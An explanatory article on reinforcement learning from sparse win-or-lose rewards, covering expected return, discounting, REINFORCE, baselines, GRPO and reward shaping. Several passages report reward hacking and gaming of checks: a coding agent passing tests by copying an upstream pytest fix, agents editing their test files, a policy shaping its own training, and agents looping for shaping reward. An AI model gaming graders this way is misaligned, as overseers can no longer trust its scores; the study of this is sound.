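# Specifying agents by occasional win-or-lose rewards: the reward hypothesis, the reward channel and the disputes over both

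## How a win-or-lose signal defines an agent's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system so that higher rewards become more likely. In many of the best-known applications, the reward carries very little detail. A chess program plays a whole game and then gets +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A language model writes a whole program and gets 1 if an automatic checker accepts it and 0 if not. The designer specifies only which results count as success, without describing good play or good code. Researchers disagree about how much a designer can specify in this way and about what a system ends up pursuing after training on such a signal, and both disputes start from the same small piece of mathematics.

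### One game as an episode

In chess, the *agent* is the player in training, and the *environment* is everything that player deals with: the board, the rules and the opponent. At each step the agent faces a *state*, here the position, and picks an *action*, here a legal move. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An *episode* is one full game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it.

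AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, worked on these terms. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scored the final position −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. No earlier move earned anything, so the return equals the final score. The designer asks for the policy with the highest expected return, an average over the chance in both players' moves:

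expected return = (+1) × P(win) + 0 × P(draw) + (−1) × P(loss) = P(win) − P(loss)

This formula determines the agent's attitude to risk. A guaranteed draw and a line of play that wins half the time and loses half the time are both worth 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for an average return of 0.28. A player with 64 wins, 36 losses and no draws would have had the same average return.

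Tournament scoring of 1, ½ and 0 only shifts and rescales these numbers, so it ranks policies identically. Football's three points for a win and one for a draw would change the ranking, because an even gamble between a win and a loss would then be worth 1.5 points and a draw only 1. The designer therefore has to decide what a draw is worth. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes a way to postpone this decision. The network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, so the designer can change the value of each outcome afterwards.

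If draws are impossible, P(loss) is 1 − P(win) and the expected return is 2 × P(win) − 1, so maximising it means maximising the chance of winning. Silver and colleagues describe the objective of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, this way. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return equals the probability of success. The margin of victory does not affect the return under either scheme.

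### What discounting changes

Nothing in that sum depends on when the win arrives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook (2018) is the standard introduction to the field, set an exercise about a robot in a maze that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. The robot shows no improvement, and they ask why. An escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand earn the same return, so a robot that always gets out eventually has nothing left to gain. One cure is to charge −1 for every step. Another is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

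return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When success earns a reward of 1 and rewards are discounted, maximizing expected return is no longer the same as maximizing the probability of success, and the difference can be large. At γ = 0.99, a certain success at step 200 is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, while a 30% chance of success at step 50 is worth 0.3 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.18. The agent therefore prefers the 30% chance, and would still prefer the earlier success at any chance above about 22%. Without discounting, it would prefer the certain success, which would be worth 1 against 0.3.

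Discounting also means that reward scales that were interchangeable without it can create different incentives. If the reward for failure is −1, a failure at step 50 contributes −0.605 to the return and a failure at step 200 only −0.134, so a losing player does better by prolonging the game. A reward of 0 for failure creates no such incentive.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction could go on for ever (with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 100) and favours reaching the goal sooner. He also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. On that interpretation, 0.134 is the chance that the agent is still running at step 200. Tasks of known length do not need discounting, so γ can be 1.

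### Sparse and binary reward

A reward is *sparse* if it is zero except at rare events, typically the end of an episode. It is *binary* if it has two possible values. The reward in chess is sparse but has three possible values. In pole-balancing, a classic exercise in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, one common scheme gives a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls, which is binary but not sparse.

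The main case today is a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. A checker then marks the whole response right or wrong. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts automatic checking among the reasons why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of those models, the model must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule can verify it. For programming contests, a compiler runs the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek also added an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, so the total reward was not purely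 binary.

The objective has the same form as in the game. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on reward design for language models, writes it as the expected reward over prompts from a dataset and responses from the model. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the model's average success rate. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that some systems give −1 for a wrong answer. Without discounting, this ranks policies in the same order.

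A win-or-lose signal can be very sparse. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a model for coding and other long tasks, an average episode ran to between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, so a pass or fail alone would give one bit of information about more than 100,000 actions. Xiaomi's graders now also compare the solutions that pass, partly to favour shorter ones, a preference that the probability of success alone cannot express. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also uses "sparse" for cases where correct responses are rare, so even the final reward is usually zero.

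A binary reward does not specify which valid output an agent should choose or how confident it should be. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies reach the maximum whenever a task has more than one valid output. If three of five possible outputs are valid, a policy that always gives the same valid one scores 1, and so does a policy that spreads its choices over all three. A plain 1 or 0 also has its highest expected value when all the probability is on one option, so it trains the answer but not the probability. For this reason, *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to state probabilities for its answers, includes the stated probability in the reward.

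The checker's verdict can also differ from the truth, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two. A failed test is good evidence that a program is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still have a fault. The expected return is therefore strictly the probability that the checker accepts the result.

### What the reward should say, and where it comes from

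Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In their chess example, the agent should earn reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. If captures earned reward, the agent might find a way to capture pieces even if it lost the game as a result. Designers can put knowledge about good methods elsewhere, such as in the policy with which training starts. The advice is a strong argument for win-or-lose signals, since a reward for the final result alone contains no assumptions about method that could be wrong. However, such signals slow learning. The advice also claims much less than the *reward hypothesis*, Sutton's claim that maximising expected cumulative reward captures all of what people mean by goals.

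Sutton and Barto also place the source of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it sits inside the robot or animal. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The computation of reward must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control because it defines the task, though the agent may know exactly how its reward is computed.

Placing the source of reward outside the agent is a modelling convention, and some writers do it differently. In Murphy's general diagram, the agent computes reward internally by comparing its state with its own goal, although in his account of the standard formal model the environment sends the reward. The convention does not protect a physical grader. If a coding agent can edit the files that hold its tests, the separation assumed in the formal model does not exist on the actual machine.

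### Three senses of "maximise"

The phrase "maximises reward", applied to a reinforcement learning agent, can refer to the objective the designer writes down, the algorithm that improves a policy on that objective, or whatever the finished policy pursues. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another, and much of the argument over reward comes from switching between them.

The objective is a formula that ranks policies. P(win) − P(loss) does this whether or not anyone ever trains anything.

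The algorithm changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it may not maximise exactly the objective as written. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives what several popular methods maximise when rewards are right or wrong. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, maximises the average probability of a correct answer. A method that samples answers and trains only on the correct ones approximately maximises the average *logarithm* of that probability. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, approximately maximises the average arcsine of the probability's square root.

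For a single question, these objectives all rank policies the same way, since each rises with the success probability. Over several questions, they can disagree. Suppose one policy answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and another gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 10%. The plain average ranks the second policy higher, 0.525 to 0.5. The logarithm ranks the first higher, because it heavily penalizes the 10% success rate. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescaled versions to the plain average. They add that the choice would not matter for a model flexible enough to reach the optimum of answering every question correctly every time.

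Designers also alter the objective on purpose, often by adding a penalty for moving far from the model's behaviour before this training. Dymetman shows that this penalty breaks the tie among perfect policies, because the ideal solution approaches the original model restricted to its valid outputs as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero. He also argues that real networks, which cannot represent that solution exactly, tend to collapse onto a few valid outputs instead.

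What the trained policy pursues is a separate, empirical question. A policy maps states to actions, and the reward need not be among its inputs. In AlphaZero, the final score was used only in the formula that adjusted the network during training. When the program later played Stockfish, it received no reward, but its search used an estimate of the expected result to choose moves, so the finished system still used something close to the designer's objective. A language model trained on pass and fail needs no such estimate. The general recipe in Davis and Recht only makes the model's successful answers more likely, however it produced them.

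In one group of tasks in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent had to repair a reported bug, and tests decided the reward. Some agents looked for the fix that the project had already published. One, working on a bug in the Python tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the repaired source. A patch copied this way can pass the tests. An agent might copy it because it aims to pass the tests or because training strengthened a habit of looking up fixes, and the score is the same in either case.

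### One episode or many

The return usually sums rewards until the episode ends, and the next episode starts afresh regardless of what happened in the last. For tasks without natural breaks, the sum has no end point, so designers discount future rewards or use the average reward per step.

Suppose a player could guarantee wins in the second and third of three games by deliberately losing the first. If the return covers all three games, this strategy earns −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, better than the expected return of 0 for a player with even chances in each game. If the return covers only one game, losing the first is just a loss. Formally, this strategy cannot work across independent episodes, but it can in a real system if files or memories persist from one episode to the next.

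Training on many episodes does not by itself extend the sum of rewards beyond one episode. Each update in *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 attempts, 16 for each of 1,568 prompts, and each attempt was a separate episode. The updates link these episodes in practice, because the results of one batch change the policy that attempts the next. But the expected return of a policy treats that policy as fixed. If a policy gave up reward now to influence its own later training, a one-episode objective would count the lower reward but not the influence.

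## How a policy is updated from a single result at the end

A game of chess yields one number, but the network that played it may have millions of parameters. Training has to use that number to adjust every parameter slightly, so that later games have a slightly higher expected return. The simplest general method is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its updates point, on average, in a direction that increases expected return. The usual methods for training language models with rewards are refinements of REINFORCE.

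### The policy gradient

The *gradient* of the expected return lists, for each parameter, how fast the expected return would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. Moving the parameters a small step along the gradient raises the expected return, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient directly would mean going through every possible game, but a little algebra replaces this with an average over games the policy actually plays.

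Write τ for an episode, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy and R(τ) for its return:

expected return = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

A change in the parameters makes some games more likely and others less likely, but it does not alter the result of any particular game. The gradient, written ∇, therefore acts only on P(τ). Since ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ),

∇(expected return) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

The right-hand side is the average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ) over games played with the current policy, so a sample of such games gives an estimate of it.

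The probability of a whole game is a long product: the policy's probability for each of its moves, times the environment's probability for each reply. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain the policy's parameters, so their gradient is zero and only the policy's own moves remain:

∇log P(τ) = ∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The designer needs no formula for how the opponent plays. Changing the policy also changes which positions arise, usually in an unknown way. The designer can estimate the gradient without knowing this effect, which Sutton and Barto regard as the main theoretical attraction of the approach.

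REINFORCE follows directly from the formula:

1. Play an episode with the current policy and record every state and action.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of each action taken, and add these gradients up.
3. Multiply the sum by the episode's result and by the learning rate, and add the product to the parameters.

In practice, trainers average the third step over many episodes. Williams studied the case where the only result comes at the end of an episode, and proved that with a single learning rate the average update equals that rate times the gradient. He had no proof that training reaches the best policy, and in simulations such algorithms tended to stop at local optima, where every small change makes the policy worse.

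### Reward scales and baselines

A policy with one parameter θ and two possible moves can show how the choice of reward numbers affects the update. Suppose the policy plays move A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise plays B. The gradient of the log-probability of the move played is then 1 − p for A and −p for B. Suppose that A always wins, B always loses and p is currently 0.25. The table shows the update to θ before multiplication by the learning rate. A positive update makes A more likely.

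| Reward for a win / a loss | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.1875 |
| +1 / −1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| 2 / 1 | +1.50 | −0.25 | +0.1875 |

For any policy, all three averages point the same way, and the average for +1 and −1 is exactly twice the average for 1 and 0. A reward of +1 or −1 is twice the 0-or-1 reward, minus 1. Doubling the reward doubles the gradient, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible episodes always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log P(τ) zero.

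Single updates depend heavily on the numbers used for a win and a loss. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, a loss leaves the policy unchanged. If they earn 2 and 1, a loss makes the losing move *more* likely, and only the larger updates after wins correct this over time. Williams compares training on rewards that are always positive to a random walk that drifts towards the better move but can still get stuck on the worse one. Rewards of 1 and 0 carry a similar risk when both moves sometimes win, because a lucky run of wins with the weaker move can raise its probability so far that the policy stops trying the other.

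The standard remedy is to subtract a number b, called a *baseline*, from the result before the multiplication, so that each update uses R − b. By the argument about constants, any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. The usual baseline is the average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the success probability p, so a win counts as 1 − p and a loss as −p. In the example, the update is now +0.5625 after A and +0.0625 after B, and both make A more likely. With rewards of +1 and −1, every update is exactly twice as large, but halving the learning rate offsets this, so the choice between the two scales hardly matters when the baseline is the average reward.

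Sutton and Barto recommend a baseline that varies with the state, since a win is much better evidence about the last move if the position was lost than if it was already winning. They tested a much simpler baseline, a single learned number, on a short corridor of three squares. One square reverses the effects of "left" and "right", and the policy cannot tell the squares apart. Plain REINFORCE worked best with a step size of 2⁻¹³. With the baseline, they could use a step 16 times larger, and learning was much faster. Williams also concluded from simulations that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning, though his theorem gives no grounds for choosing one baseline over another. He found no convincing advantage in using the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, which differs slightly from the average reward.

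### Group-relative updates in language models

A language model trains on thousands of different problems, and the right baseline for an easy problem is much too high for a hard one. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gets its baseline by having the model attempt each problem several times. It scores each attempt by its *advantage*, the reward relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

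Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed and the rewards are 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and the advantages come out the same. The division has removed even the factor of two. (Code that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

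| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The advantage then replaces the result in REINFORCE and multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of every token in the attempt. As a safeguard when training makes several updates from one batch of attempts, GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio moves outside a set range around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

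If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. This is the extreme case of a general pattern. With the average reward as baseline, successes occur with probability p and count as 1 − p, while failures occur with probability 1 − p and count as −p. The average update is therefore

p(1 − p) × (average ∇log P(τ) over successes − average ∇log P(τ) over failures)

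The bracketed term is the direction that separates successful attempts from failed ones. The factor p(1 − p), the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)) in large groups and reduces the difference to about 5 times. This division also produces the arcsine objective that Davis and Recht derived for GRPO.

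In small groups, the chance of getting both successes and failures also matters. *F-GRPO* gives it as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ for N attempts. With 8 attempts, it is 99% at p = 0.5, 90% at p = 0.25 and under 8% at p = 0.01, so most of the computation spent on very hard problems produces no update. If each failure had a reward of −1 and there were no baseline, eight failures would still change the network. But if the model has no chance of success on the problem, those changes are noise that averages to zero.

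Some designers therefore choose training problems by their success rate. *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 8 attempts per problem before training and gave more weight to problems with an estimated p(1 − p) near its peak. It did not rule out problems with no successes, since a model with a small chance of success can fail all 8 attempts. The full method, which also used other criteria such as variety, beat the strongest rival selection method by about 4 percentage points on two models and by 0.5 on a third. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the p(1 − p) weighting.

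Group sampling also affects which successes a model learns to repeat, because an update directly reinforces only the correct attempts in the sample. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, but only 2% of its attempts use a particular unusual method. *F-GRPO* gives a formula by which a group of 8 has an 84% chance of producing an update without containing that method. The chance is 48% for groups of 2, because both attempts often get the same result and produce no update, and below 8% for groups of 128. The medium-sized groups that most trainers have enough compute to run are therefore the most likely to strengthen common solutions at the expense of rare ones. To counter this, *F-GRPO* proposes shrinking the advantages on problems that the model already solves often. For one model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts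 from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* means working out which actions in an episode deserve credit or blame for its result. REINFORCE and GRPO do almost none of it within an episode. They multiply every action's gradient by the same number, so an agent that wins a game becomes more likely to repeat its blunders along with its good moves, and one that loses becomes less likely to repeat even its best moves. Williams, who described this version of REINFORCE as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past time steps, found it especially slow.

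The method still works on average, because games with a blunder are lost more often than games with a good move. Suppose a player wins half of all games, but only 40% of those with a particular rare blunder. With 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a baseline of 0.5, the blunder gets +0.5 in 40% of its games and −0.5 in the other 60%, for an average of −0.1. The noise in each game is about five times the size of this average. The player needs roughly 100 games containing the blunder before the average is two standard errors from zero, and a chess player has many possible blunders to unlearn.

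When rewards arrive throughout an episode, a simple way to improve the update is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, since it cannot have caused earlier ones. This doesn't help when the only reward is a single result at the end, because that result comes after every action.

For a language model, an advantage of +1.73 applies equally to the key step of a proof, a false start the model later corrected, and every "so" and "the". It also applies to actions the designer would not want repeated. If an agent in Xiaomi's coding tasks had passed the tests by copying a published repair, training would have reinforced its search for that repair along with its legitimate debugging.

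### Learning to predict the result

The main alternative is to learn to predict the final result at every step. A *value function* V(s) estimates the expected return from state s if the agent continues with its current policy. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, V(s) is the estimated chance of winning from that position.

Changes in this estimate provide credit for individual steps. The *temporal-difference error* compares the prediction before a step with the reward received plus the prediction after it:

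δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With a win-or-lose reward and no discounting, r is zero until the end, so δ is simply the change in the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the estimates during a won game are 0.50, 0.60, 0.35, 0.80 and finally 1 for the win itself. The errors are +0.10, −0.25, +0.45 and +0.20. They add up to 0.50, which is the result minus the first prediction. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 would have given this same 0.50 to each of the four moves. The temporal-difference errors divide it among them, and the second move loses credit even though the player won. (Each error also includes luck and the opponent's reply, so a single error is still a noisy judgement of a move.)

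The value function also has to be learned, and there are two basic ways to do it. A *Monte Carlo* method is applied after the game ends and moves the prediction for every position towards the final result. *Temporal-difference learning* moves each prediction towards the next one, so predictions can be updated before the game is over. At the start of training, only the final position has a reliable target. As the predictions for positions just before the end improve, they become better targets for earlier positions, and information about winning and losing gradually spreads back towards the opening.

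Learning one prediction from another is called *bootstrapping*. Sutton and Barto explain that it makes updates less noisy but introduces bias, because errors in later predictions carry over into earlier ones. A method that uses temporal-difference errors to train a policy is called an *actor–critic* method, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. If the critic overrates a kind of position, the actor gets credit for reaching it, at least until the final results correct the critic. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this problem and does not need to train a second network, but it gives every token of an attempt the same advantage.

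Unlike hand-written rewards for partial progress, a value function learned this way adds no new goal from the designer, because its predictions derive from the final results.

### TD-Gammon, AlphaZero and self-play

Temporal-difference learning had its first famous success in backgammon. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that took a backgammon position as input and estimated the result of the game. It had no separate policy network. For each roll of the dice, the program looked at the positions it could reach and moved to the one with the best estimate. After each move, training shifted its estimates for earlier positions towards the new estimate, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The network began with random parameters and learned by playing against itself. Later versions, which added some hand-designed inputs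 and a shallow search, played nearly as well as the best human players.

AlphaZero used the final result differently. Its network had two outputs for each position: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran a search of 800 simulated lines of play, guided by both outputs. Training then moved the result estimate for each position towards the actual result of the game, which is the Monte Carlo method and not temporal-difference learning. It moved the move probabilities towards the choices that the search had preferred. The final score therefore never multiplied the gradient of a move's log-probability, as in REINFORCE. A blunder in a won game did not become more likely just because the game was won, provided that the search preferred something else. This kind of credit assignment depends on a simulator that can try out different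 moves from the same position, which the rules of chess provide. (Whether a system that plans in this way pursues reward is a separate dispute.)

Both programs trained by *self-play*, which also keeps the p(1 − p) factor from vanishing. A beginner might win one game in 10,000 against a world-class opponent, so a batch of 1,000 games would have a 90% chance of containing no wins, which would leave nothing to distinguish good play from bad. The same problem would arise if a strong player won every game against a very weak opponent. When a program plays a copy of itself, the opponent improves at the same rate, so the win rate in decisive games stays near one half, where results carry the most information.

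Draws weaken this effect. Between equal players with scores of +1, 0 and −1, the variance of the result is 1 minus the probability of a draw, so it falls from 1 with no draws to 0.1 when 90% of games are drawn. Backgammon has no draws, and its dice keep a program from playing the same game over and over. AlphaZero had no dice to vary its chess games, so it added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

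A win rate that stays at one half cannot measure progress, so Silver and colleagues needed outside opponents such as Stockfish to show how strong AlphaZero had become. Self-play does not guarantee steady progress either. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where strategies beat each other in a circle, a new version can defeat the previous one but lose to an older one.

### Finer credit for language models

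Most tasks for language models have no opponent that grows stronger with the model, and many have no easy way to try alternatives from the middle of an attempt. Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's group comparison and supplement it with information about which steps mattered.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader itself to work out which actions affected the score. A program that judges an online purchase may check the product type, the required features, the chosen options and the price, then combine these checks into one score. VICT keeps the checks separate and uses the log of the attempt to link each one to the actions that changed, revealed or finalised the fact being checked. It then alters the checks in the grader's formula to find which ones decided the score, and adds a limited correction to the advantages of the linked actions. In a failed purchase, a useful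 search can therefore still earn some credit, while a premature click on "buy" gets more of the blame. If the evidence for a link is ambiguous, the action keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, VICT raised the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters from 77.6% under GRPO to 93.7%. On WebShop, which simulates online shopping, it raised the rate from 66.1% to 83.6%. A smaller model gained more, 18.2 and 24.9 points. When Li and colleagues linked checks to actions at random, the larger model scored only 79.4% and 67.3%, close to plain GRPO. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from crediting the right actions and not merely from a more varied signal. VICT beat the best competing credit-assignment methods by a smaller margin, between 2.3 and 7.4 points.

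VICT needs a grader that a programmer can split into separate checks, which rules out most learned judges. Each adapter took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training took 12 to 17% longer. A link shows that an action affected something the grader checks, but not that success depended on the action. Li and colleagues give no guarantee that their correction leaves the best policy unchanged, so VICT may still alter what training favours even though it does not change the reward.

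*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to single tokens using the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, breaks this activity down into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. SAEPO compares the features at each token with those in other attempts at the same problem, and gives a token extra credit if it resembles tokens in the correct attempts more closely than tokens in the incorrect ones.

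The average benchmark score rose in every combination of three models, two training algorithms and two subjects. The largest gains were 6.63 points in mathematics and 5.57 in programming, but several were below 2 points, and some individual benchmarks stayed level or fell. To test the credit signal directly, Zhao and colleagues had another model insert an error into each of 304 correct reasoning steps. The credit scores of the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point dropped from 74% to 17%. Correcting 120 faulty steps raised the credit scores by only 0.16 standard deviations.

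The signal responds to vocabulary as well as to errors. In geometry problems, the highest-scoring features corresponded to words such as "volume" and "spherical", and the lowest to words such as "if" and to punctuation. A token can resemble those in correct attempts because it belongs to the topic, even if it did not contribute to the answer. SAEPO also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, though only during training. Like VICT, it adds nothing when all attempts at a problem get the same result, including when they all fail.

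## Rare success and the case for rewarding progress

Suppose a task consists of twenty choices between two options, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. An agent that chooses at random needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average to succeed once. Until then every attempt gets the same reward, so no baseline or method of credit assignment can help. Even in a much easier task with a success rate of 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups of 8 attempts contain a success. In the other groups, all attempts get the same reward, which leaves no differences for GRPO to use.

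Feedback on progress would make the task easy. If the agent learned after each attempt where its first wrong choice was, it could correct that choice and continue from there. It would guess wrong on about ten of the twenty choices and succeed after about eleven attempts.

### The information in one result

A result with two possible values carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average is about 0.011 bits. A success at that rate carries about ten bits because it is so unlikely, and a single success in the twenty-choice task reveals all twenty right choices. But at a 0.1% success rate, an agent needs about a thousand attempts on average to succeed once.

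Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text, which gives them a target at every token instead of one result per attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The estimate doesn't measure useful learning, since many of the bits in ordinary text concern wording that hardly matters, while a pass or fail concerns exactly what the designer wants.

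Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also looked at performance, using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. It found that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited. The shortage of information from rewards also doesn't explain Ord's result by itself. A constant shortage would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor, whereas Ord describes gains that need steadily more computation.

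### Rewarding results or rewarding progress

Designers disagree about what to do when success is this rare. Some follow Sutton and Barto's advice and reward only the result, so that the agent does not learn to pursue subgoals for their own sake. Others reward progress as well, because an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from a reward for success. Adding rewards to make learning easier is called *reward shaping*.

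Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recount two well-known failures of shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer, but the agent rode in circles. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the course quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way, but it drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished it.

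Both agents found a loop they could repeat to collect more reward. Suppose a bicycle gets a reward of 1 for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 each time. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so an agent that maximises this reward has a reason not to arrive.

### When a small error in the reward is enough

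The boat's reward was clearly a poor description of winning a race. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward can cause the same failure even when it is almost right. Their example has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M. To reach it, the agent must pass through the instrumental goal, which subtracts 1 from its total reward. Afterwards the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance. The agent can also choose to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

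If the wait averages 98 steps and M is 101, an agent that always pursues the terminal goal earns 101 − 1 = 100 in a cycle of 100 steps, or 1 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the designer adds a little of each state's *value* to the true reward. Value here means the future reward that an ideal agent expects from that state, compared with the agent's long-run average. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 but has a value of 98, because the large reward comes next. The table shows the effect of this change.

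| Reward used in training | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if the agent pursues the terminal goal | Average if it stays at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 101 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 97% true reward, 3% value | 0 | 1.97 | 100.97 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Value alone | 0 | 98 | 100 | 1.98 | 98.00 |

With 3% value in the mixture, the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal, although the reward is still far higher at the terminal goal. In this example, the best behaviour switches at about 2%. The general theorem is that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst possible behaviour if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

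The example requires that the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often and can easily remain in a state that has high value but gives below-average reward. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example, though they expect the problem to be more general. They point to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers had trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, which was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could reach the real goal at most once, but it could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

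### The shaping theorem

Rewarding the agent only for *changes* in value avoids this problem. In the three-state example, moving to the instrumental goal would add 98, staying there would add nothing, moving on to the terminal goal would add 2, and returning to the common state would subtract 100. These changes sum to zero over a full cycle, so they don't favour one cycle over another.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close the state is to success. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent earns its usual reward plus

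F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the original task. Whatever the potential, every policy that is best for the shaped reward is also best for the original one.

The proof is short. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the additions contribute the following amount to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, so

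shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

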